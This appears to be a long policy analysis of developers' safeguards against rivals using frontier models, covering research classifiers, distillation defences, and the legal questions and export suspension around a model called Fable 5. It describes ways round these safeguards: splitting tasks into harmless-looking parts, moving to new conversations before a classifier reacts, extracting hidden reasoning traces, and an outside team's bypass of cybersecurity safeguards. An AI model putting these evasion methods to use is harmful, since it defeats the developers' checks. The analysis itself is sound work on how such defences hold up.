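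Older models were also good at some of the restricted work. In Anthropic's test of writing faster kernels, Mythos 5 achieved a 431-fold speed-up and Opus 4.7 a 372-fold one. Anthropic equates a 300-fold speed-up with 40 hours of human work. The test may not resemble kernel work on unusual chips, but it suggests a rival whose kernel requests fell back to an Opus model in June still got a lot of help.

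The fallback then improved. By 1 September, customers could use Opus 5, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* describes as close to Fable 5's frontier intelligence at half the price. Opus 5 has no research classifier, so less than three months after Fable 5 came out, a rival could use a model of nearly the same quality for all of its frontier research. The safeguard therefore worked much like a short delay in releasing Fable 5, and only for the requests the classifiers caught. The restriction on Opus 5.5 may have the same effect if a later model of similar quality has no research classifier.

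### How much of a rival's work does the safeguard cover?

We can't infer what share of a rival's work was affected from Anthropic's estimate of 0.03% of traffic, because nearly all of Claude's customers do something other than develop AI. We can get a rough idea from the estimate that the affected traffic came mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations produced 0.1% of all traffic, the safeguard would affect about 30% of their requests. But companies that develop AI probably use Claude more than most customers do. If the organisations produced 1% of all traffic, the share would be about 3%. With the three-times-faster fallback, affecting 3% of requests would reduce the speed-up in the example only from 1.92 to 1.91.

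The estimate also predates the visible version, which may flag more requests. The number of requests is also a poor measure of their importance. A laboratory might send thousands of requests about test scripts for every one about keeping a large training run stable, but the answer to that one might save it weeks. A narrow safeguard could therefore matter more than the 3% figure suggests if Anthropic restricts the right tasks. Anthropic is well placed to choose them because it knows which problems delay its own research.

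### Finding rare requests

Because frontier AI research is such a small part of a popular model's traffic, even an accurate classifier makes many mistakes. Suppose that 300 requests in every million are in scope, which is the same 0.03%. A classifier that catches 90% of them flags 270. If it also flags 0.1% of the other 999,700 requests, it adds about 1,000 false alarms. Only

270 / (270 + 1,000) ≈ 21%

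of its flags are then correct, or about one in five. To make half of the flags correct without missing more of the real cases, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.027%. Anthropic could instead flag only the most obvious requests, but then it would miss more of the disguised ones.

Anthropic says on its support page that, as of September 2026, its false-positive rates were lowest for biology, distillation and frontier model development, but it doesn't give the rates. If a false-positive rate means the share of harmless requests that a classifier flags, most flags could still be wrong even when the rate is very low. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early finding that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback for any reason. Up to 5% did, and a session can contain many requests, so these figures don't show how often the research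 classifier was wrong.

Request screening works much better when the provider knows something about the customer. Suppose Anthropic applied the same classifier to a company that trains frontier models, and 10% of the company's requests were in scope. Out of a million requests, the classifier would correctly flag 90,000 and wrongly flag 900, so 99% of its flags would be correct. Anthropic says on its support page that it is beginning to consider "a range of account trust signals" for its Opus models. The value of customer information is one reason request screening and refusal of service work better together, though the companies with the most to hide are the least likely to identify themselves.

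A developer can also look for patterns over time. If a disguised rival sends 1,000 in-scope requests from one account and the classifier catches only 10% of them, the account still collects 100 flags. An ordinary account that sends as many harmless requests collects about one. The rival can reduce this difference by spreading its work over many accounts and mixing in ordinary requests, though this is somewhat more expensive and less convenient.

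### Why frontier research looks like ordinary engineering

Much of the work AI laboratories do is also done elsewhere. Any company with a large website has to spread jobs over many machines and recover when one fails. Search engines remove duplicate pages, as developers do when they prepare training text. University researchers train small models to test new ideas, and frontier laboratories often do the same before paying for a large experiment. A request to compare two learning rates on a small model may therefore come from a student or from someone planning the next frontier model.

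A rival can also divide a large task into parts that look harmless. Instead of asking for a system that trains a model on 10,000 chips, its engineers could ask for:

- a program that removes near-duplicate documents from a large archive
- a scheduler that restarts failed jobs
- a library that saves and reloads large arrays of numbers
- a faster way to send data between machines.

Each of these has many other uses. The engineers can then combine the pieces themselves, or ask an open-weight model to do it.

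But a rival that splits up the work loses some of the benefit. An agent is most useful when it can see a whole project, find out how the parts interact and test its changes. Anthropic's classifiers review everything the model reads, including files and search results, and Anthropic notes that material the user didn't type can therefore trigger a fallback. The classifiers might flag an innocent-looking request because it comes with the source code of a pretraining system. To avoid this, the rival would have to give the model less context and leave more of the planning and assembly to its own engineers.

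Even when an agent sees the whole task, a classifier may take a while to recognise it. Anthropic reports that in a test of Fable 5's separate cybersecurity safeguards, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts at hacking tasks, but only after an average of 27 turns. A hacker may gain little from 27 turns of help without a finished attack, but an AI researcher could keep the partly finished code, start a new conversation and continue with a different model. The system card's description of the research classifiers doesn't include figures for how many in-scope requests they catch or how quickly.

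To disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, Anthropic now charges for requests that the research classifier blocks before the model has written anything. The charge is unlikely to deter a company. At Opus 5.5's list price of $4 per million input tokens, a blocked request of 2,000 tokens costs 0.8 cents, so 10,000 attempts to find a wording that gets past the classifier would cost $80. The risk of losing its accounts and having to get new ones is probably a stronger deterrent.

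### What if every leading developer restricted the same use?

If every leading developer successfully restricted the use of its models for frontier AI research, followers would lose much more help, because they would have to use their own models or open-weight ones. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models were about four months behind the frontier in early 2026, so the joint restriction would resemble delaying followers' access to the best research tools by about four months.

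Kwa estimated that uplift at Anthropic was 1.6 in late 2025 and 2.4 in the next quarter, when staff had Mythos Preview. If such a delay left a follower with an uplift of 1.6 while the leader had 2.4, Greenblatt's formula implies that the follower's research would go about 20% slower than with full access. This is far more than the roughly 1% slowdown that the formula gives for moving a sixth of the work to a slower fallback. But this case is unusually favourable to the restriction, because Mythos Preview was a large improvement over the models before it.

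To succeed, restrictions would have to cover nearly all AI research use, which is hard to detect. Companies would also have to keep their research classifiers even when dropping them could win customers. A follower could still train on a restricted model's answers to ordinary coding and mathematics questions, which research classifiers aren't designed to block.

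## Can developers prevent distillation?

The research safeguards on Claude don't stop a rival from training on its ordinary answers. To prevent that, developers try to keep distillers from getting accounts, hide the parts of the output that teach a student model most, and block requests that seem designed to extract those parts. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both reported large improvements in these defences. But each company measured its own defences, and most of the figures are about hidden reasoning traces, which are only part of what a rival can learn from.

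### Keeping distillers out

A developer can check who its customers are before selling them access. Anthropic refuses to sell Claude in China, and in February 2026 it tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups because distillers most often used these to set up fraudulent accounts. These checks are weakest against resellers, which can open accounts elsewhere and pass on requests from companies that can't buy access themselves. Anthropic found one network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, mixing distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

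Developers therefore also look for accounts that behave alike and ban them together. After the July campaign against its models peaked, OpenAI traced related activity to more than 15,000 users, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. OpenAI had shut the campaign down by 28 July, four weeks after the first requests and three days after the peak.

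Asianet Newsable reports that OpenAI says it has acted against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week in 2026 over unauthorised distillation, and that the pace rose significantly over the summer. These counts don't measure how much data the accounts obtained before OpenAI stopped them. The pace may have risen because OpenAI got better at finding distillers, because there were more of them, or both.

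Banning accounts quickly matters more than banning many of them. In the campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba, accounts averaged about 1,150 exchanges each. If Anthropic had banned every account after 100 exchanges, the same campaign would have needed about 288,000 accounts instead of 25,000. At a hypothetical $5 an account, the cost would have risen from $125,000 to $1.44 million. A large company could afford that, but it would struggle to open so many accounts without leaving signs that connect them.

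### Protecting hidden reasoning

OpenAI and Anthropic normally show customers a summary of a model's reasoning, or none of it. The model still needs its earlier reasoning to continue a long task, so OpenAI's API gives the customer's software an encrypted copy to send back with the next request. According to Tom's Hardware, this means OpenAI doesn't have to store the reasoning. Customers can't read the encrypted copy, but the model can, so OpenAI also has to stop the model from revealing what it contains.

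OpenAI strengthened its protection against distillation in GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. It trained the models to refuse requests for their hidden reasoning and added classifiers that check the requests and the answers. The API now ties the reasoning to the conversation that produced it, and older models with weaker safeguards can't read it, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展*, a Chinese news report.

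In November 2026, OpenAI published the results of an internal test comparing GPT-6 Astra, which had the original safeguards, with GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the new ones.

| Reasoning that the attacker tried to recover | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| From an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| From the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

OpenAI ran the attacks itself, using AI models that adapted their approach as they went. The attacks were black-box, meaning the attackers could only send requests and read the replies. According to IT之家, the results combine data from six attacking models.

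If each attempt succeeded independently at these average rates, an attacker would previously have needed about two attempts to recover a trace. Against GPT-6.2 Astra, an attacker who chose the easier of the two targets would need about 111 (1/0.009), or about 60 times as many.

But attempts aren't independent. An average of 0.9% could mean that every method rarely works, or that nearly all methods fail and one works most of the time. In the second case, a rival that found the working method could use it until OpenAI noticed. The test also doesn't show how well the safeguards would withstand months of work by human experts, or whether a student model would learn less. It didn't cover visible answers or tool commands.

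Outside researchers have repeatedly recovered reasoning that developers tried to hide. In early July, a group recovered hidden reasoning from models made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. After the companies acknowledged the report, the same attacks no longer worked, according to Tom's Hardware. In August, the security company Xint found a flaw in a part of OpenAI's API that fixes made that month hadn't covered. OpenAI repaired it on 23 October and paid Xint $6,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers*. Hidden reasoning therefore remained exposed for about two months after OpenAI had supposedly secured it. Xint didn't train a model on what it recovered.

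### Classifiers and what Anthropic measured

Anthropic reported on its own defences on 12 October. Like OpenAI, it restricts how reasoning moves between accounts and models. It also uses a two-stage classifier to block attempts to extract reasoning and limits how much persistent abusers can use its models, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*.

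Anthropic says distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before. According to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, the company describes its new safeguards as about as robust as those that keep Claude from helping to build biological weapons, and puts their false-positive rate below 0.1%. At that rate, a software company whose agents send 50,000 harmless requests a day could still have up to 50 blocked.

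KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* notes that nobody has independently audited the reduction Anthropic claims, and that it covers only Anthropic's own platform. If distillers switched to methods that Anthropic's classifiers don't recognise, its figures would improve even though distillers were still getting the traces.

Even if the reduction is real, it could leave a rival with useful data. A distiller that used to collect a million traces would still get between 10,000 and 100,000. Muennighoff and colleagues used only 1,000 to teach a model to reason at length. Anthropic says it doesn't know how long its defences will withstand new techniques, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*.

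Anthropic also says it turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic to fight distillation. By the earlier estimate, the four campaigns it had described by June produced about 91 billion output tokens. The trillions probably include input and requests from resellers' ordinary customers, so we can't compare the two figures directly. Still, they suggest the known campaigns were a small part of the traffic Anthropic considers suspicious.

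### Making outputs harder to learn from

Instead of hiding a reasoning trace, a developer could show customers a version that is bad training data. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) introduced a method that does this while the model is writing. A small proxy model stands in for the unknown student. At each step, the software estimates how much training on each possible next token would harm the proxy, and makes the harmful tokens more likely. In simplified form, it picks token v with a probability proportional to

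p_T(v) × e^(λh(v))

where p_T(v) is the teacher's original probability, h(v) is the estimated harm to the student, and λ sets the strength of the defence. When λ is zero, the teacher writes normally.

Suppose the teacher gives a nonsensical token a probability of 0.1%, and λh is 3 for that token and zero for the sensible ones. The nonsensical token becomes about 20 times more likely, rising to about 2%. Over a trace of 500 tokens, we would expect about ten nonsensical tokens. Some would only annoy the reader, but others could send the model's own reasoning in the wrong direction.

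Later researchers report damage of this kind. *Answer-then-Edit* (2026) finds that strong protection often comes with notable drops in the teacher's accuracy and makes its language less natural. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) gives examples in which the final answer is still correct but the reasoning mixes languages or contains meaningless fragments. Running the proxy model while the teacher writes also takes extra computation.

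Newer methods try to avoid these costs:

- *Answer-then-Edit* lets the teacher finish its reasoning and answer normally, then edits the trace. This protects the answer's accuracy, since the edits come too late to affect it.
- *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) targets phrases in which the model talks to itself. They contain little reasoning but have an outsized effect on the student's training, because the student finds them hard to predict. The method rewrites the trace while keeping the information that a human reader needs.
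- *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) concentrates on the few sentences that matter most to the rest of the reasoning. Students trained on the altered traces do worse than students trained on the originals, though the text stays coherent.

The last method could mislead customers as well as the student model, because it subtly changes the most important sentences in a trace that customers may read to check the answer.

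These methods mainly help developers who want to show full traces, which OpenAI and Anthropic don't. A rival can also throw away traces that look damaged. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that Chinese companies already use quality checks to detect countermeasures in the outputs they collect. Javaheri and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning can repair a poorly taught student applies here too, so a student's score right after distillation may overstate the protection.

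The American agencies nevertheless recommend altering outputs for suspected distillers. According to Help Net Security, their suggestions include varying the answers, limiting the depth of reasoning, making the style inconsistent, and switching to a weaker model without notice. The answers should stay correct, but a customer whom the provider wrongly suspects would still get worse service without knowing why. Anthropic withdrew its hidden research safeguard in Fable 5 within a day because customers objected to having their service degraded without being told.

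### Watermarks

A watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words. The developer might use a secret key to mark half of all tokens as favoured at each step, then make the model choose favoured tokens slightly more often. Readers wouldn't notice the pattern, but the developer could detect it by counting favoured tokens. If the pattern is consistent enough, a student model trained on the text may pick up a faint version of it.

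Suppose an ordinary model picks favoured tokens 50% of the time, and a student trained on watermarked text picks them 51% of the time. For that difference to be four times the standard error, the developer would need to examine

(4 × 0.5 / 0.01)² = 40,000 tokens

of the student's writing. Anyone can generate that much text in a few minutes from an open-weight model. This could supply what is missing from the accusations against Chinese companies, which is evidence that they trained on the answers.

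Watermarking doesn't make the answers less useful for training, however, so it can deter distillation only if somebody punishes the companies it exposes. The pattern fades if the follower rewrites the text or mixes it with a lot of other data. The developer would also have to rule out that the student model had picked up the pattern from answers posted online.

### Sharing information between companies

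A distiller that loses access to one model can move to another. By April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information about adversarial distillation, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. A list of suspicious accounts or network addresses from one company can help the others spot the same campaign before it grows. Cloud companies and resellers need to take part too, because many of them sell access to the same models. OpenAI is still working to give models hosted by its partners the same protections as those it hosts itself, Tom's Hardware reports.

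Sharing doesn't help much if one company's safeguards are much weaker than another's. In October, The Information reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models. Its sources said that Anthropic's tighter defences had pushed the two companies towards OpenAI. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* stresses that the sources were anonymous and that nobody has published technical evidence. But the report is consistent with OpenAI's finding that attacks on GPT-6 Astra's original safeguards often succeeded. If the report is true, Anthropic protected Claude, but its rivals could still distil another frontier model.

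### What useful answers give away

None of these defences can make a good answer useless as training data. A customer who pays for a working program has to receive it, and a rival can then train a model on it. The same is true of an agent's tool commands. Developers can make answers less informative, but only by making the product worse for everyone.

A rival could also obtain a model's answers without querying it, by buying conversation logs from legitimate users or from a business that already stores them. Ten thousand programmers who each had 30 exchanges a day would produce 13 million exchanges in about six weeks, as many as Anthropic attributed to MiniMax. The developer could forbid customers to sell their logs, but it would have trouble detecting the sales because it would see only ordinary use.

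Purchased logs have drawbacks. The rival can't choose the questions, so it may get thousands of similar requests and few that cover the skills its model lacks. It also can't use the teacher model to grade or correct the student model's work. And many logs would contain private code or personal information that the users have no right to sell.

### Government measures

Because a developer can't punish a foreign company, the American government has considered doing so. In an April memo, White House adviser Michael Kratsios promised to share information about distillation campaigns with American companies, help them coordinate, and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable, according to ASIS International's *Distillation AI Systems*. The newsletter Seriously Risky Business, on Lawfare, doubted that this would frighten Chinese laboratories. The think tank IAPS wanted the White House to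 name the legal powers it would use, and its *AI Distillation Attacks* suggests the Entity List, which is the Commerce Department's export blacklist, or a 2022 law that protects American intellectual property.

The main bill in Congress is the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which Representative Bill Huizenga introduced on 15 April. It would require the State Department to publish a list of people and companies that had run or directed attacks in the past year. The Commerce Department would have 210 days to decide whether to put the attackers it identified on the Entity List, according to LegisLetter's *H.R. 8283*. The president could also impose sanctions.

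The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 43 votes to 0, according to The Lobby News, but it apparently hadn't become law by December. In June, its text also appeared in an amendment published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), which counts training with the model owner's permission as legitimate research. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by the end of November, lawmakers were trying to add several chip bills to the annual defence bill. Bills that haven't passed when the new Congress meets in January lapse, so supporters would have to reintroduce the distillation bill.

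The Center for Data Innovation (2026) thinks that existing laws on computer fraud and trade secrets probably can't stop state-affiliated extraction on an industrial scale. But it wants the bill changed to avoid discouraging legitimate research. A narrower proposal, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would require the standards agency NIST to work with companies to define distillation attacks and develop voluntary standards for preventing them. Two representatives introduced it on 26 October, and it went to the House science committee, according to The Korea Times' *US bill names N. Korea, Iran among countries of concern* (2026).

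Blacklisting matters most to a company that still has access to US chips to lose. Lau and colleagues report that by May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of 75,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Alibaba. The threat of losing them might have influenced Alibaba, but none of them had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted shipments of its H200 chips to China. On 16 November, the department issued a rule aimed at Chinese developers who rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. This could limit distillation indirectly, because training a student model also requires chips.

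Other proposals would make distilled models less profitable. In November, two House committee chairmen urged a ban on Chinese models in federal systems and in high-risk parts of critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Chinese developers would lose some American users under such a ban, but their main market is elsewhere.

After the April memo, a Chinese official called the claims behind these measures groundless and told the United States to "stop suppressing China's technological development", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Administration Vows Crackdown on Chinese Companies 'Exploiting' AI Models*. If the United States imposed sanctions, China could retaliate by restricting Chinese open-weight models, which companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash use. That would also hurt Chinese developers, who publish their models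 partly to win users abroad.

### How much do the defences slow a rival?

The table uses the earlier gap model to estimate roughly how far behind a follower would be if defences halved the rate at which it closes the gap by distillation, or reduced that rate to zero. The follower starts four months behind and, without these defences, closes 5% of the gap each month by distillation. It works at 1.2 times its unaided pace, while the leader works at 1.5 times its own.

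| Distillation | Lag after three months | Lag after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4.0 months | 4.0 months |
| Halved | 4.3 months | 5.0 months |
| Stopped | 4.6 months | 6.4 months |

These inputs are invented, but they show why defences have to last. If a fix halves distillation for three months before rivals find a way around it, the leader gains about nine days, then gradually loses them once distillation resumes. Rivals also keep everything they collected before the fix.

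The defences of late 2026 probably reduce distillation by less than half. They make exact reasoning traces much scarcer, but a rival can still learn from answers, summaries and tool commands, and then use reinforcement learning. I expect the defences to delay a determined and well-funded rival by a few weeks over the first year, and perhaps by a month or two if every leading developer adopted them and kept repairing them. A follower with few chips would lose more time, because it can't easily replace the missing traces with its own reinforcement learning.

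## What do restriction and withholding cost, and what are the alternatives?

Research safeguards and defences against distillation slow a determined rival by perhaps a few weeks or months. They also affect academics, safety researchers and paying customers, and they leave a private company to decide who may use the best research tools. Whether the delay justifies these drawbacks depends a good deal on how the leading developer uses the extra time.

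### The case for restriction

A careful developer with a long lead can spend months testing a model and still stay ahead. According to Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power*, some people suspect that Anthropic also wants a big lead for an unstated reason, to make an eventual pause more likely. During a pause, the company could move its compute to alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

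Restricting a model is also much milder than banning AI research. Rivals can still train whatever they like, and Anthropic declines to do some of the work for them. A more careful company does not seem obliged to help a rival that takes fewer precautions. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks it "reasonable and good" for Anthropic to stop customers from using its product to build competing models.

These arguments assume that the leader is more careful and will use its lead to work on safety. Anthropic's own statements leave it unclear whether it would use a lead that way. In June 2026, it said the world should have the "option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". But according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, it indicated that it wouldn't pause alone, because the least cautious developers could then catch up. If the leader uses a longer lead only to get further ahead, restriction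 helps the leader but does little for safety.

### Objections and replies

Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, objects to one company having this much control. He wrote on Interconnects that such a powerful technology will never settle under "singular control by a private company". He expects governments to want AI either under their own control or open to everyone, and he thinks an open ecosystem is far safer.

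Fable 5's safeguard fell well short of singular control, because customers could use other companies' models and, within three months, the similar Opus 5, which had no research classifier. The objection would be much stronger if every leading developer adopted the same restriction. Lambert's alternative also has a serious drawback, because open weights help careless developers as much as careful ones, and nobody can withdraw them later.

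Other critics doubted Anthropic's motives. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic accused of ‘secret sabotage’ as Claude Fable 5 silently limits capabilities*, quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, who wrote that the hidden version of the safeguard greatly strengthened the argument that "AI safety has been hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs." Ball soon had a commercial interest himself, as he had taken a job at OpenAI by 19 June, nine days after Goldman's article (Page, 2026, *Two Drinks with. . . The Trump Adviser Headed to OpenAI*).

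Anthropic also had plenty of commercial reasons to protect its lead. Earlier that month, it had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. But a company that sincerely worried about safety might impose the same restriction. Transformer argues that outsiders can't determine the motive, and that who gets to decide matters more. It adds that forcing a company to sell to its competitors would have drawbacks too.

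Researchers also feared losing a valuable tool. Lambert said he could not trust "the best AI model in the world" to work in his own field. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, warned that the restriction would hinder people who use AI to study cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Critics quoted by Understanding AI worried that academics would no longer be able to benchmark the model properly. If Fable 5 secretly weakened its answers, a benchmark would measure its weakened performance.

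Anthropic dealt with the benchmarking problem by making the safeguard visible, so testers can now see when a different model has answered. It told Fortune that its restrictions "do not affect the vast majority of coding and ML [machine learning] work". Mowshowitz replied to complaints about lost access by describing what Anthropic would otherwise have sold: "The alternative to Fable was never Mythos. The alternative is Opus." On this view, a researcher whose request falls back to Opus 4.8 is no worse off than before Fable came out.

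Most researchers probably lose little. With a good fallback model, a restriction does little to slow science, for the same reason that it barely slows competitors. A safeguard that left users with no AI help on the restricted work would set researchers back much more. A rival could then use its own models, which a university department usually doesn't have.

Restrictions are especially likely to affect safety research because much of it looks like frontier development. For example, studying whether different pretraining data makes a model more honest requires a pretraining pipeline. The classifier's mistakes add to the problem. Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, called Fable 5's safeguards "a little too trigger-happy" at launch, though he meant all of them, including those for cybersecurity and biology.

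A researcher who suspects that a model's answer has been secretly weakened may repeat work or avoid the model altogether, even if the answer is good. Mowshowitz wrote that "you can't have people nervous to talk to your model" and argued that visible fallbacks would be less disruptive than invisible ones, even if they affected ten times as many requests and organisations.

Andrew Ng, who once led the Google Brain research team, argued more broadly that every AI developer, including Anthropic, has built on openly published research. One example is the Google paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. Ng called the restriction a "raw demonstration of power". He asked readers to imagine Microsoft forbidding customers to write competing software with its tools, or Google forbidding them to research rival search engines.

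Ng's comparison to a search engine works well for routine programming help, but less well as models take over more of the research. A search engine helps an engineer find a paper, while a model that designs and runs experiments is closer to a hired researcher, and companies don't normally send their researchers to work for competitors. Ng's point about published work still holds, because Anthropic now withholds more from others than earlier researchers withheld from Anthropic.

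### Should the leader give up its own model?

Willison (2026) quotes a proposal from Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the nonprofit research group Fast.ai, that would reverse Anthropic's policy. Howard suggested that the company with the top-ranked model should agree not to use it for frontier AI work, while everyone else could. He claimed this would stop the frontier from advancing "by definition" and avoid a dangerous imbalance of power. Howard said he doesn't want to slow AI down himself, but that a leading company that says it does should start with itself.

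Howard's proposal would not stop the frontier from advancing, because another company could use the top model to build a better one. Suppose the best model lets any team work at 1.5 times its unaided pace, and the second-best model at 1.4 times. The leader is two months of unaided work ahead, and both companies have the same number of chips. Under Howard's rule, the leader would use the second-best model and the follower would use the best. The frontier would then advance only about 7% more slowly than if the leader had used its best model.

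The follower gains a tenth of a month's work each month, so it takes the lead after 20 months. It must then stop using its own best model for research, while the former leader may start using it. The companies would alternate in the lead, and neither could turn a small advantage into a lasting one. Howard's argument about power is therefore stronger than the one about pace. But the rule also lets every follower, including the most careless, use the best research tool.

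If the leader had to give up AI help entirely, its pace would fall to 1, and the follower would overtake it in four months. The frontier would move a third more slowly during that time. Howard's wording doesn't require the leader to give up all AI help, since it covers only the top-ranked model.

A developer would also have good reason to avoid ranking first. It could delay testing a finished model, or keep the model internal, as Anthropic did with Model 2. Even honest rankings can be too close to identify a leader, as Epoch AI's were for the models that OpenAI and Anthropic released in February 2026.

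To verify compliance with the rule, inspectors would need to see what the leader's staff ask the model to do. This is easier than screening customers in one way, because inspectors would know who the users are and that many of them do frontier research. But the company owns the logs and the chips, and it could run a copy of the model without recording it, so inspectors would need continuing access to every data centre where the model could run and a way to account for how the chips there are used.

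They would also need a definition of frontier AI work. If a company trains its next model on a billion tokens of practice problems that an earlier model wrote, the earlier model has contributed to frontier research even if no researcher consulted it. Anthropic could adopt a version of the rule now, but its rivals would have no way to verify that it was complying.

### Can a developer enforce a ban on building competitors?

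In the main legal analysis of these bans, *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2025) are sceptical of them. A software licence normally lets a customer copy something that copyright protects. Henderson and Lemley argue that copyright largely doesn't protect a model's outputs or its weights, so an AI company may have nothing to license. Several companies even give customers the rights to the output while forbidding them to use it to compete.

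The company could still argue that the customer agreed to the terms, whoever owns the output. But contract law in the United States is mostly state law, and federal copyright law can override it, which is called preemption. A court may refuse to enforce a contract term that in effect creates a private copyright over text that federal law leaves free to copy. American courts disagree about how far preemption extends. Henderson and Lemley think bans on competing are likely to be even harder to enforce than bans on harmful uses.

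A contract also binds only the people who agree to it. A follower that trains on Claude's answers from a public website may never have accepted Anthropic's terms. Henderson and Lemley find that laws against computer fraud and breaking digital locks also offer limited help. When they wrote, companies had suspended some accounts, but none had sued for money or a court order to stop.

Henderson and Lemley see good reasons for many of these terms to be unenforceable, since the terms discourage honest research and restrict competition. They would prefer legislators to decide which uses of AI are harmful, though they acknowledge that developers would then have fewer tools against misuse. The rules academics face are also inconsistent. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Muir and colleagues, 2026) found that the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI vary substantially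 in how strict they are.

None of this gives a rival a right to use Claude. Anthropic can close an account or send a request to a weaker model without going to court. The weak terms matter mostly when Anthropic wants to punish a company that already has Claude's outputs. A rival that lost access would have to rely on competition law to get it back.

### Does competition law protect rivals?

An AI developer that refuses to sell model access to a rival probably doesn't violate US antitrust law. Even a monopolist may usually refuse to deal with a competitor, and the Supreme Court's 2004 decision in Verizon v. Trinko made successful challenges rare. A 1985 case about a ski resort that stopped selling a joint ticket with its neighbour established a narrow exception for a monopolist that ends a profitable arrangement with a rival in order to harm it. Anthropic stopped selling to customers such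 as Windsurf, but the exception would apply only if Anthropic had monopoly power.

Anthropic probably can't cut a company off from frontier models on its own, because a company that loses access to Claude can switch to a similar model. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) cites an estimate from Menlo Ventures, an Anthropic investor, that Anthropic had 40% of the market for business customers at the end of 2025, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. A customer that all three companies refused would have to rely on weaker or open-weight models.

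Brookings worries mainly about companies that build applications on these models, because Anthropic's terms also forbid competing products. Brookings supports a rule against unreasonable discrimination between similar customers, but thinks Congress is unlikely to pass one. Even under such a rule, Anthropic could argue that a frontier laboratory isn't similar to a law firm and that safety justifies treating them differently.

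Legal scholars disagree about how urgently regulators should act. *Can American Antitrust Law Keep Up With Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) warns that integrated AI companies could unlawfully exclude rivals by restricting access to essential inputs, though it isn't clear how courts will respond. Barnett (2026), in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy*, criticises American, European and British regulators for investigating this young market before anyone could identify significant harm to competition.

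European Union law is somewhat more favourable to rivals. Article 102 of the EU's main treaty forbids dominant companies from abusing their position. In Bronner, a 1998 case about newspaper delivery, the EU's Court of Justice said that refusing to supply a rival is abusive only if the rival has no real substitute for the service, the refusal is likely to eliminate competition from the rival, and there is no objective justification.

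The court relaxed this in February 2025, in a case about Google's Android Auto. It held that shutting out another company's app can be abusive even if the platform isn't indispensable, provided that the dominant company built it for others to use. A rival could argue that an API is such a platform. It would first have to show that Anthropic is dominant, which is difficult with a 40% share, and Anthropic could defend itself on security grounds. The outcome is uncertain because letting an app work with a car's display is quite different from helping a laboratory build a replacement for Claude.

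Competition law in the US and Europe is much stricter about agreements between companies than about one company's own decisions. Anthropic's refusal to help a rival is a choice about its own product, but if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agree to refuse the same rival, they may be organising an illegal boycott. Joint restriction would slow followers most, but it also carries the greatest legal risk unless a government requires or authorises it.

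### The suspension of Fable 5

The American government can also end access to a model. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 came out, the Commerce Department applied export controls to it and to Mythos 5. The controls required Anthropic to keep both models from all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't check customers' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

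The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got past some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities and written code that showed how to exploit one of them. Anthropic says that less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities in its tests. The Center for AI Safety still thought a way around the safeguards could be a real national security risk, because Anthropic itself had judged the model too dangerous to release without them.

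Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time, but the classifier also raises more false alarms in ordinary coding. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and users regained access the next day, 19 days after losing it. Some American organisations had been allowed to use Mythos 5 again from 26 June. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it remained unclear what Anthropic had changed to satisfy the government's concerns about foreign users.

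The suspension harmed people who had nothing to do with the dispute. Legion, a legal technology start-up, sued the government, saying that each day without Fable 5 was eroding its ability to survive, Thubron reports in *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*. Security experts led by Alex Stamos wrote that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders", according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*. Ng expected the episode to push other countries towards models that nobody can take from them, including open-source ones. If he is right, the suspension will have helped some of the followers that American policy is trying to slow down.

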